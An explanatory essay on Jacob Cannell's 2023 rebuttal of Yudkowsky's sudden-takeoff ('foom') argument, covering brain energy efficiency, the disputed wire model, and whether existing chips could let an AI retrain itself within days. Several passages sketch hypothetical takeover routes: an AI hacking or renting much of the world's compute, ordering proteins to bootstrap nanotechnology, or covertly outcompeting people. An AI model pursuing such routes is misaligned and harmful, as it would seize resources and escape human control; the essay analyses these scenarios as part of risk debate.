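# Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2" and the dispute over a sudden AI takeoff

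## Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff and Cannell's answer

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience, deep learning and graphics-chip programming, published the essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* on 27 April 2023. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the argument over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. The essay is about "foom", slang for a takeoff so sudden that an AI goes from about human ability to far beyond all of humanity within days or hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea famous and expects such an AI to kill everyone. Cannell concluded that a fast foom is "possible but unlikely".

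Cannell defines foom as an AI growing by several orders of magnitude within days or hours, then killing or disempowering humanity. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six of them make a factor of a million.) Growth on that scale is roughly the gap between one person and human civilisation. It would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated online in late 2008 whether AIs could improve themselves in this way. Two readers who commented on Cannell's post expected people and AI systems working together to make AI about a hundred times more capable in six to twelve months. That would be alarming, but it is too slow to count as foom in Cannell's sense, and he does not argue against it.

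A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Cannell estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, took perhaps 10^25 FLOP to train. In his view, an AI can only produce a smarter successor by training one, so each round of self-improvement requires its own training compute, which a given set of machines takes time to perform.

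Cannell also relies on the idea of a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. For example, a bigger car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel. A young technology starts far from the frontier, so its engineers find improvements with almost no trade-offs, but these run out as the field matures. Cannell's example is video games, where each new generation of hardware gave programmers several times more power, and within a few years they had found out what it could do. Programmers exhausted the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, long ago, and nobody, however clever, is likely to make it run Unreal Engine 5, a modern graphics engine. On this argument, intelligence applied to fixed hardware soon runs out of large improvements to find. One commenter objected that game studios try to save programmers' time but hardly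 try to save computation, and guessed that unlimited money could at least halve the computing power that *The Witcher 3* needs. The objection is fair for games, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a million.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky set out the efficiency side of his view in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue. It mainly argues that comparing computers with brains cannot show when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general ability of a person, will arrive. He argues that the computing power AGI needs depends on how much its builders know, so the requirement falls every year as knowledge accumulates, though nobody has charted how fast. He is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use.

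Yudkowsky argues that the brain's hardware and software are both far from optimal. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a brain can fit no more than about a hundred sequential steps into an act of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous amount of work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine can't always imitate a fast sequential one. Exact circuits can also imitate noisy ones more efficiently than noisy circuits can imitate exact ones. Brains must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal, which Yudkowsky estimates makes them half a million times less efficient than physics allows. General intelligence is also much newer than neurons, so evolution has had much less time to refine the brain's software, which he puts at under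 1% of the theoretical maximum.

Cannell replies to the first of these that a chip with almost 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it takes one step at a time, and that the systems now approaching general intelligence are highly parallel computations on graphics chips. This describes well how engineers build AI, but it does not refute a weaker claim, defended by one of his more sympathetic commenters, that fast sequential steps make possible some useful algorithms that brains can hardly run. The commenter was still about 80% confident that Yudkowsky was wrong about a millionfold advantage on the tasks that matter.

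Even if a much better mind is possible, an AI may not find it quickly enough for a takeoff in days. To support that speed, Yudkowsky gives a further argument, which he recalls making to the futurist Ray Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing on its old schedule for decades after machines matched people. Yudkowsky answered that the schedule reflects the pace of human thought, and that AIs thinking thousands of times faster could put thousands of subjective years into new computing technology in one calendar year.

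In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, which surpassed everything people had learned about the game after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason for human ability to be a barrier in other fields either. He adds that a much smarter system could learn from far less evidence than people need and would not have to wait for human industry. For example, it could email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order and persuade someone to mix the proteins, which would assemble into the first stage of a microscopic factory.

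Speed matters so much to Yudkowsky because a sudden takeoff would leave no chance to learn from failure, as engineers normally do. He thinks people could solve the problem of giving an AI safe goals if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligence kills everyone. Cannell accepts this part of the argument. He calls the sudden scenarios the most obviously dangerous ones because humanity could not learn from its mistakes in them.

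Yudkowsky's case may no longer depend on a takeoff that lasts only days. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier (2025), reviewing it in *More Was Possible*, complained that a fast takeoff is central to the book's argument but gets only two sentences in the introduction. She also reported that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, said his arguments do not depend on one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply on LessWrong, defends his position and points to the book's story of an AI takeover, which Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote around AIs that cannot improve themselves much and do not become vastly superintelligent until humanity has already lost control. The reply compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth, where earlier spaceflight helps but there is still only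 one chance to deflect it.

The book's argument does not need a takeoff within days, but Collier has a point about its certainty. If AI improves gradually, developers get years of practice on systems that resemble the dangerous one, and it becomes harder to see why they must fail. A commenter under the same reply similarly conceded that MIRI's case might be plausible without a radical discontinuity, but could not see how it could then be certain. So even if Cannell is right about everything in his essay, it answers Yudkowsky's arguments from 2021 and 2022 but only part of the later book.

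### How the second post came about

Cannell's answer builds on his earlier post *Brain Efficiency* (2022), which treats the brain as a physical learning machine and assesses its use of energy, space, time, circuitry and data. If the brain is near the practical limits of efficiency, engineers who build an AI to match it will already have used up most of the available improvement, leaving little room for a sudden takeoff.

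In April 2023 Cannell used this argument against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the first of the two posts. He attributed four assumptions to Yudkowsky: the brain is inefficient hardware; the mind is badly written software; both leave enormous room for improvement, above all through nanotechnology; and an AI's mind would be something like a random draw from a vast space of alien minds. Cannell wrote that if the first two are wrong, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". He disputed the fourth by arguing that language models learn from human writing and so end up rather like people.

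On 24 April a forum member called DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. In the discussion, Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", but denied that he needed a stronger claim. If someone warns that next week's bomb test will set the atmosphere on fire, he said, it is enough to show that this bomb will not, without proving that no future technology could. On 26 April another member announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and Cannell matched the sum. The organiser promised to reward serious engagement with the physics whoever turned out to be right, and left the implications for foom outside the contest.

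A user called habryka raised a different objection under the first post, asking why efficiency should matter when a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell agreed that brute force can overcome inefficiency up to a point and that energy is not a tight constraint on early AGI. He also agreed that AIs will end up much smarter than people, mainly because they will run faster on much more power. He said he was disputing only the specific scenario in which an AI on existing hardware very quickly rewrites itself into a superintelligence. He had not made this clear in the first post, and at least one critic had read him as saying that humans are already near the limit of intelligence.

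Cannell's second post, published a day after the prize, largely repairs the first. He begins by defining foom and discusses only that. He changes "little to no room" to "possible but unlikely". He had insisted that Yudkowsky's figure for the brain's wastefulness referred to ordinary computers. He now allows that Yudkowsky may have meant reversible computers, hypothetical machines that save energy by not erasing information, and argues that, if so, they agree about the brain. He sensibly drops most of the material on alien minds, which bears on whether an AI would be hostile but hardly on how fast it would grow. He replaces it with the Pareto frontier, an estimate of how long an AI would need to retrain itself on the world's existing chips, and a formula.

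### The formula and the closed routes

Cannell measures intelligence by its power over the world. The quantity he chooses is the mutual information between the actions open to an agent now and the states of the world it could observe later, or roughly how much its choice of action says about what will happen. An agent whose choices make no difference to anything scores zero. To score highly it must predict the consequences of what it does, which takes a good model of the world, and a good model takes a great deal of computation to learn. Writing *I* for this quantity, J for joules of energy and $ for money, his limit is:

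*I* = min( *I*/FLOP × FLOP/J × J , *I*/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $ )

In words, an AI's intelligence is software efficiency (how much capability it gets from each operation), times hardware efficiency (how many operations it gets from each joule or dollar), times the joules or dollars it has. Energy and money are separate budgets, so there is a product for each, and the smaller product sets the limit. A gain of six orders of magnitude could come from a factor of a hundred in each of the three terms, or from a factor of a million in one of them. Better chips help only if they get more operations from the limiting budget. Better software raises both products, which fits Cannell's remark that most of the uncertainty about foom is in software.

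The formula is true almost by construction, because the units cancel. It is useful because anyone who predicts foom has to say which term will jump. Cannell then goes through the terms.

- **Hardware efficiency.** New chips take months or years to bring out, and the technology is approaching its own frontier. Nanotechnology could bypass the chip factories in Yudkowsky's story, but Cannell thinks living cells are already close to the best nanomachines that physics permits. An AI that used them would end up with something like a million brains in vats, which would need years or decades to learn anything.
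- **Resources.** An AI could rent or steal existing chips, but in his estimate the world does not have enough of them to supply the missing orders of magnitude in a few days.
- **Software efficiency.** A sudden leap requires a radically better design that both evolution and human researchers have missed, and he considers the chance of one low.

Cannell's conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of these arguments, since one open route would be enough for foom. He names four developments that would make some forms of foom more likely: evidence that matching the brain takes less computation than he thinks, breakthroughs in training a model across scattered machines, a much larger market in chips for hire, and faster progress in chip manufacturing. He also says he is withholding part of his evidence, because the search for a fooming design is hard to tell apart from the search for AGI itself.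 His reason is respectable, but readers cannot check the evidence he withholds. He allows Yudkowsky's side the same excuse for not publishing a detailed proposal.

One objection is that Cannell focuses on the wrong part of Yudkowsky's argument. A commenter cited a passage from Yudkowsky's older essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which the AI makes its large gains by doing better computer science than its inventors. It uses computing power that it already has or can rent, without waiting for new chip factories, and nanotechnology arrives towards the end. If that is the theory, the energy efficiency of neurons has little to do with it. Cannell replied by citing the same essay, where Yudkowsky writes that changes to the AI's code will at some point "hit a ceiling", and that nanotechnology is the quick way past it. Without nanotechnology, only the slow process of making chips remains.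 Cannell added that he had argued against large software gains too.

The commenter has the better reading of Yudkowsky. In the essay, the climb to superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years, and the AI gains a great deal before it reaches the limit of what better code can achieve. If that limit is far enough above human ability, an AI could be extremely dangerous before it used a chip factory. Much of Cannell's case therefore rests on his claims about software, although he wrote far more about the physics.

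A critic in the prize discussion pointed to the same weakness, accepting nearly all of Cannell's physical claims but finding them far from enough to rule out foom. Cannell replied that neither he nor Yudkowsky could settle the matter beyond doubt, and that he meant his claims to shift the odds. He argued that if evolution built efficient hardware, it probably did well on the brain's learning algorithms too, because it optimised both over the same period.

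A reader pointed to the industrial revolution, when a few new ways of thinking from Renaissance Europe sped up progress across the world without any change in human brains. A modest gain in an AI's underlying ability might speed up invention in the same way, and the exotic technologies would follow. Cannell responded that such advances build up outside the brain, through writing, printing and computers, in a long and fairly steady progression. The reader agreed but thought this lowered the odds of foom only a little. The formula doesn't settle the question, because it limits how much intelligence a given budget can produce but can't be used to work out how much would be enough to overpower humanity.

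### What Cannell expects instead

In the second post, Cannell still expects AI to bring an "enormous transformation", because AI systems can run much faster than people by using far more resources, and can keep absorbing knowledge without dying. Asked in the comments about the longer run, he said David Roodman's model of economic growth was the best guide he knew. In that model, growth becomes infinite in 2047. Cannell did not expect things to become really strange until the late 2020s.

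Cannell thinks the outcome could be very bad. In the first post's section "The Risk Which Remains", he writes that if AI does cause human extinction, it will probably do so slowly, by outcompeting people economically until they can no longer afford what keeps them alive. An AI that wanted power would work covertly and could be patient. His main hope for preventing this is to test new systems in simulations before release, much as governments now simulate nuclear weapons, though he saw little sign that the world was coordinating to make such tests standard.

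In a comment under the first post, Cannell put the probability of doom at perhaps 5% to 10%, compared with above 50% for Yudkowsky. Several readers wished he had said so at the top of the post. He also agreed that AI is the dominant risk humanity faces, and that the difference between their estimates does not obviously lead to major disagreements over policy.

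## How close the brain is to the physical limits of computation

Yudkowsky thinks the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. Cannell thinks it comes within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. Most of this difference arises because they use different limits. For the work of a single synapse, Cannell's minimum energy for familiar kinds of machines is nearly twenty thousand times the minimum for any conceivable machine.

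### Erasing and moving a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and setting it to 0 regardless leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot shrink, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by warming up. The least heat for one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) Physicists first measured this little heat in 2012, by tracking a tiny bead as it moved between two wells in a laser trap, according to *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012).

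Ordinary computers erase information constantly. If one adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the original numbers can't be recovered. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run the calculation backwards, for instance by storing the 3 along with the 8, and could in principle use far less energy. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* recounts that Charles Bennett began studying reversible algorithms in 1973 and that later researchers worked out how much extra time and memory they need.

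Moving a bit, unlike erasing one, has no minimum energy requirement. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. This matters because brains and chips consist mostly of interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between their parts.

### The energy of one synaptic operation

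A synaptic operation is the work that one synapse, a junction between two nerve cells, does when a signal arrives. Cannell likens it to reading a stored weight, multiplying the signal by it and updating it, as an artificial neural network does. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 of these operations a second on about 10 watts. At the lower rate, each one uses:

10 watts ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^-13 joules ≈ 600,000 electronvolts

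In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the minimum energy for such an operation near 6,000 electronvolts. He assumes 8-bit precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, and an analog device, which represents a number by a physical quantity, such as how many ions cross a membrane. A count of ions varies randomly by roughly its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, ions. Cannell estimates about 100,000, at somewhat under a tenth of an electronvolt each.

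DaemonicSigil replied that physics does not require multiplication to be analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital multiplication can use less than 16 × 0.02, or 0.32, electronvolts.

| Minimum for one operation | Energy | Gap at 10^14 operations a second | Gap at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell, 8-bit analog | about 6,000 electronvolts | about 100 | about 10 |
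| DaemonicSigil, 8-bit digital | under 0.32 electronvolts | about 2 million | about 200,000 |

Uncertainty about the brain's speed changes both gaps equally, so better neuroscience would not settle the argument. Precision affects Cannell's gap more. He cites measurements that put the average synapse near 5 bits, and if every synapse worked at 5 bits, the same rule would give a minimum of about 100 electronvolts and a gap of about 6,000. He answers that each extra bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy, so the most precise synapses dominate the total. That is reasonable, but 8 bits is the top of the range he considers, and the gap could easily be wider than he estimates.

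Yudkowsky raised a simpler doubt in a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse, thousands of ions then flow through the cell membrane, and the cell has to pump all of them back. Each step is irreversible. He did not see how such a system could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit, and said the calculation "fails a basic sanity check". Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. By his reading of the engineering literature, a digital circuit that did the same work would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, each using about 10 electronvolts with its wiring. The total is 100,000 to a million electronvolts, which is about what the brain uses.

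This is a good answer to the accusation of waste, since an analog signal needs many ions to be precise. But it doesn't show that a mind needs so many analog multiplications. Another commenter compared them to the motions of gas particles. Simulating a gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but the gas isn't performing 10^15 useful operations. Cannell accepted that the brain might use its synapses inefficiently and considered this a question about software.

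### What a reliable bit costs

If the brain were half a million times less efficient than it could be, the ideal machine would use little more than 1 electronvolt for a whole synaptic operation. Cannell considers this impossible for an ordinary computer because he thinks a single reliable bit already needs that much energy. Heat jostles particles, so a bit holds its value only if an energy barrier protects it. *Brain Efficiency* gives a room-temperature error rate of 49% for a bit with 0.02 electronvolts and 1% for one with 0.1. Errors become very rare at about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

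DaemonicSigil objected that the energy needed to hold a bit differs from the energy lost in erasing it. The energy barrier that holds a bit matters only while the bit is needed, so a machine can lower the barrier before erasing the bit and recover most of the energy. DaemonicSigil later calculated that about kT, or 0.03 electronvolts, is enough to erase a bit very reliably.

Cannell had cited Michael Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, for the higher figure. Frank eventually joined the discussion and explained that he had been writing about conventional designs, which throw the signal's energy away. More elaborate methods can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses of them ignore the energy needed to run the control mechanisms. So DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, while Cannell's figure is fair for conventional chips.

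DaemonicSigil's broader complaint was that Cannell had presented engineering difficulties as thermodynamic limits. A future inventor, human or artificial, might find a way to make optical or superconducting wires practical, but could not get around a thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that the engineering difficulties are severe. Light has a wavelength about a thousand times longer than that of the electrons in a chip, so optical parts are bulky. A fully reversible computer also has to keep its intermediate results, and it accumulates errors that an ordinary computer erases. He suspected that large reversible computers would work best away from Earth's heat and noise, perhaps on the dark side of the moon.

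### Do wires have a minimum?

Cannell's most disputed claim is about ordinary wires, which he models as rows of "tiles", each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit arriving from its neighbour and erases the one it held before. In the prize discussion he defended this model by imagining a wire cut in half. He argued that each half is still a wire that needs 1 electronvolt to deliver a reliable bit, so the two halves need 2. Cutting them again raises the total to 4, and so on down to the smallest possible piece.

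With 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per tile, the model predicts a loss of 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (1 femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which matches real chips well. For the brain's wiring, it gives a minimum power of 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell's minimum for the synapses is in the same range, so he concludes that a brain using 10 watts could become only about ten times more energy-efficient.

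Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejected the tiles altogether. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. Neighbouring pieces never hold different values, so the whole wire holds only one bit. Because nothing gets erased between them, Landauer's argument does not apply.

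If the model is wrong, its match with real chips' energy use needs another explanation, and Byrnes offers a convincing one. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because that is much easier. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes's estimate, which uses the transistor voltage and the wire's capacitance instead of tiles, is also close to real chips' energy use. Avoiding the waste would take billions of microscopic voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Researchers have demonstrated some of these in laboratories, but Byrnes was not expecting them in commercial chips soon.

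Ege Erdil, another participant, found the tile model strange but doubted that anyone could beat its predictions by a large factor, and suggested testing it on a real cable. A physicist called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, then calculated the loss for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. If a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz enters the cable, about nine tenths of its power turns into heat. By a standard theorem of information theory, the rest can deliver about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than 1/150 of the lower end of Cannell's range.

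Cannell replied that he had been describing the wires inside chips and had never proposed a minimum for every kind of wire. This was a retreat, since earlier in the same discussion he had predicted that no ordinary electronic wire at room temperature could use less than 2 femtojoules. He also said that real cable equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, but spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered devices at each end of the cable. Cannell then estimated the energy for a coaxial cable from the motion of its electrons, and his result was about as low as spxtr's.

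The cable shows that the tile model is not a law of nature, but a thick cable behaves differently from the wires inside a chip. DaemonicSigil, who had made a similar calculation, agreed that the result did not apply to chips. A signal travels through a long cable as a pulse, but a chip's wires are so short that each bit has to charge or discharge the whole wire.

### The cooling objection and the prize

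*Brain Efficiency* also argues that heat keeps the brain from being much smaller. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth of its present width, giving off the same 10 watts, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A critic pointed out that his formula is for objects that lose heat only by radiation, as in empty space, whereas blood cools the brain and fans or liquids cool chips. The critic added that a smaller brain would have shorter wires and so produce less heat.

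Cannell said that he had meant the temperature only as a starting point, and that shrinking a brain does not reduce the energy its synapses use. He is probably right that a smaller brain would be harder to cool. However, data centre engineers can pump in liquid far colder than blood, so a limit that cooling sets for animals is weak evidence about what an AI could run on.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, announced the result in July 2023 in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes received $150 each. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but wrote that he was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found much of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs sensible.

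### What is left without the tiles

This is less of a problem for *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* than for *Brain Efficiency*, because *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* claims only that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for ordinary computers. Cannell denies that a computer could match the brain's capabilities on a millionth of the energy without being much bigger or slower. Reversible computers might use that little energy if they were much bigger or slower, but he doesn't think they would help bring about a sudden takeoff.

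The best evidence for the weaker claim is a comparison with real machines, which doesn't depend on a theory of wires. Cannell estimated that a graphics chip from 2021 used about 300 watts to match the brain's raw rate of operations, 30 times what the brain uses. But being more efficient than today's chips does not put the brain at the frontier. Yudkowsky cited a report that analog circuits could do a neural network's multiplications with a hundredth of the energy that digital circuits use. Cannell thought that sounded about right, and said that graphics chips are far from the best use of existing chip technology. If the whole computation improved that much, analog chips would be about three times as efficient as the brain. Cannell warned that the overall improvement might be smaller, because fetching the stored weights from memory also takes energy.

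The remaining argument is a forecast about engineering. It is strong enough for Cannell's main purpose, since an AI that has only days must use existing chips, but it is much weaker if the AI has years to design new ones.

### Serial against parallel computing

Cannell also uses energy to explain why neurons are slow, which Yudkowsky had counted against the brain. He estimates that a computer built like the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. With only 10 watts, a designer can have a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one, and Cannell argues that the huge one is better for learning because it can store more experience.

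This explains why an animal with a limited energy supply thinks slowly. The same reason doesn't apply to a machine supplied with megawatts of power, and Cannell himself expects speed to be the greatest advantage of digital minds. The energy argument also doesn't rule out useful algorithms that need fast sequential steps.

### Reversible chips since 2023

Cannell dismissed reversible computing partly because "nearly nobody" was working on it, and described the field as roughly Frank and some graduate students. That was an understandable exaggeration even then. Frank had built test systems at MIT in the 1990s, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. He later gave up the work, then returned to it and built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, rigorously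 worked out how efficient reversible computers could be and found that they must still give off some heat, though much less than conventional ones.

Earley is now chief technology officer of Vaire, a London company that has built a reversible test chip called Ice River. Its circuits pass energy back and forth like a pendulum so that later operations can reuse part of it. In May 2025 the company said early tests suggested that many computations could use half as much electricity, as Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune*. TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* puts the saving at around 30% and describes this as unlikely to persuade the operators of large data centres to invest. The chip's logic consists only of simple components such as adders. Earley told eeNews Europe that this was deliberate, because the team had put most of its effort into the part that recycles the energy.

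People are now working on reversible computing, but Cannell was right that it was far from practical use. A saving of 30% is tiny beside a factor of half a million. The longer-term prospects are less favourable to his argument. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than conventional ones. If a conventional chip uses 30 times the brain's energy, a reversible chip at the upper estimate would be more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, but even that would be only a first step towards such a gain.

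## Whether an AI could get enough computing power quickly

An AI that has only days to improve itself must use chips that already exist. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell calculates how long the world's chips would take to train a smarter successor. The world's AI chips now have perhaps forty times the computing power he assumed in 2023, but training runs have grown about as much, so his conclusion is less outdated than his figures.

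### Cannell's calculation

Cannell treats a human life as a training run. A brain learns for about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, at about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, which makes 10^23 operations. Only synapses that receive a signal perform operations, whereas a graphics chip normally computes every connection in a network, so he thinks a chip might need 10^16 FLOP/s to match the brain. That raises the total to 10^25 FLOP. He then adds another factor of ten because graphics chips calculate about a thousand times faster than they can fetch data from memory.

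Cannell therefore estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4, which he considered close to general intelligence, took about 10^25. The estimate assumes a good design, since a bad one could use just as much computation and learn nothing.

For the supply of chips, Cannell worked from Nvidia's annual revenue of $27 billion and a price of about $27,000 for each flagship chip. He concluded that the company made a few hundred thousand high-end AI chips a year. They lose their value within a few years, so he put the world's stock below a million. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, a million chips give:

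1,000,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day

Cannell rounds this to 10^26. He assumes that each level above human ability takes ten times the training compute of the level below, which gives these times:

| Training run | If human level takes 10^24 FLOP | If human level takes 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First level above human | 3 hours | 12 days |
| Second level | 28 hours | 4 months |
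| Third level | 12 days | 3 years |

Cannell writes that an AI starting from 10^24 FLOP could perhaps climb three levels in a week. The three training runs add up to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 13 days. A week is enough for only two levels and half of the third, so Cannell's estimate is too fast, an error in Yudkowsky's favour. Three levels multiply training compute by only a thousand. Multiplying it by a million would take about 35 years on the same chips.

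Even the faster schedule needs four things to be true together, which Cannell considers unlikely:

- The AI has the money or the hacking skill to take over a very large share of the world's chips for at least a day. He guessed that about a tenth were available to rent, and that renting every flagship chip would cost about $20 million a day.
- Its design is far better than anything other teams are working on.
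- Training across machines scattered around the world works about as well as training in one place. Otherwise the AI can use only a tenth to a hundredth of the chips, and each round takes 10 to 100 times longer.
- Training a human-level AI takes 10^24 FLOP or less.

Cost is the weakest of these obstacles, since many companies could afford $20 million. The last condition looked doubtful even in 2023, because GPT-4 had used ten times as much without reaching human level. Better algorithms could change that.

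One commenter questioned whether an AI would need many large training runs, since it could mostly fine-tune existing models (give them short extra training) and combine them into better systems. Cannell replied that large runs are the only way current models gain much lasting knowledge, and that a system that learned continuously, as a brain does, would still have to do the same training, but spread over time. This is a good answer if large gains always take a lot of training, but a limited number of chips would not rule out a large gain from an adjustment that needed little computing power.

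### Nanotechnology as a short cut

Cannell rules out nanotechnology as a way around the chip factories because he thinks living cells are already about as good as nanomachines can get. His *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that energy efficiency is the main constraint on any tiny machine that copies itself by rearranging matter, and that cells copy DNA with close to the least possible energy. He infers that computers built by such machines would learn as slowly as brains do.

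Cannell's step from efficiency to speed is questionable. He expects AIs on silicon chips to outpace people by using far more energy, and he doesn't show why artificial nanomachines could not gain speed the same way. But someone would have to invent them first, and he has good reason to doubt that an AI could do so within days. One generally sympathetic commenter expected nanotechnology to matter more in the long run than Cannell admits, but thought that making ordinary chips faster would be a more practical route to a sudden takeoff.

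Slow-learning brains could still be useful to an AI after a takeover. Another critic imagined an AI that had killed everyone and could no longer make chips, but could grow brains in vats and use them to rebuild industry over decades. That scenario is frightening, but rebuilding over decades is too slow to count as foom.

### A brain the size of a factory

The user habryka, who had raised the idea of a factory-sized brain, thought one power plant's output would probably be enough for such a brain to overpower humanity. Cannell replied that a typical plant produces 1 gigawatt, enough for a data centre with about a million graphics chips. He estimated that Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold to supply the chips, and that the data centre would probably cost over $100 billion. He expected it to produce something like a GPT-5, and doubted that even 100,000 copies of such a model could easily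 disempower humanity.

SpaceXAI has since built a data centre almost exactly like this one in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its profile *Colossus 2* that the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. The site cost about $36 billion and can supply its computers with 946 megawatts. Cannell overestimated the price, but the industry took three years to reach this scale.

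A bigger machine also doesn't necessarily think faster. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips to hold it in memory, and that those chips would run about 1,000 copies at roughly human speed. A million chips would run a million copies rather than one mind thinking a thousand times faster. This limits the factory-sized brain, though a million copies working together could still be dangerous.

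Another critic pointed out that electricity is cheap. An AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need about 10 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage in rich countries. Cannell largely agreed, except for robots, which have to carry their own power supply. He added that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. This limit is weak reassurance, since 250 million expert workers would be a formidable population.

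AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is around 1% of Cannell's figure for the world's power, so energy could become a serious constraint if AI's use grew another hundredfold. For now, he and this critic agree that chips will run out before energy does.

The same critic thought the world might already make enough chips for a takeover. Cannell's earlier work on brain efficiency had said that the graphics chips Nvidia sold in 2021 matched the raw speed of 5 million brains. The critic allowed that memory limits might reduce this to 5,000, but argued that Hitler and Stalin had each seized much of Europe with only one brain. Cannell explained that his total included consumer chips with too little memory for serious AI. His explanation corrects the count but doesn't address the comparison with the dictators. However, both dictators needed years,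 and millions of people to obey them, so the comparison supports a slow takeover better than a sudden one.

A third objection is that an AI slightly smarter than people might take off by designing much better chips, running on them and repeating the process. Chip production is slow, as Cannell points out, so this is very unlikely within days, but an AI with several years could make a lot of progress this way.

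### The calculation with the chips of 2026

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It can perform about half as many at 16 bits, which matches Cannell's 10^15 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026. Most of the sales estimates behind these figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

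| Chips, in H100-equivalents | Three levels, if human level takes 10^24 FLOP | One level, if human level takes 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| World stock assumed by Cannell, 2023: 1 million | 13 days | 12 days |
| World stock, January 2026: 15 million | 21 hours | 19 hours |
| World stock, end of 2026: about 40 million | 8 hours | 7 hours |
| Colossus 2 alone, August 2026: 1.1 million | 12 days | 10 days |

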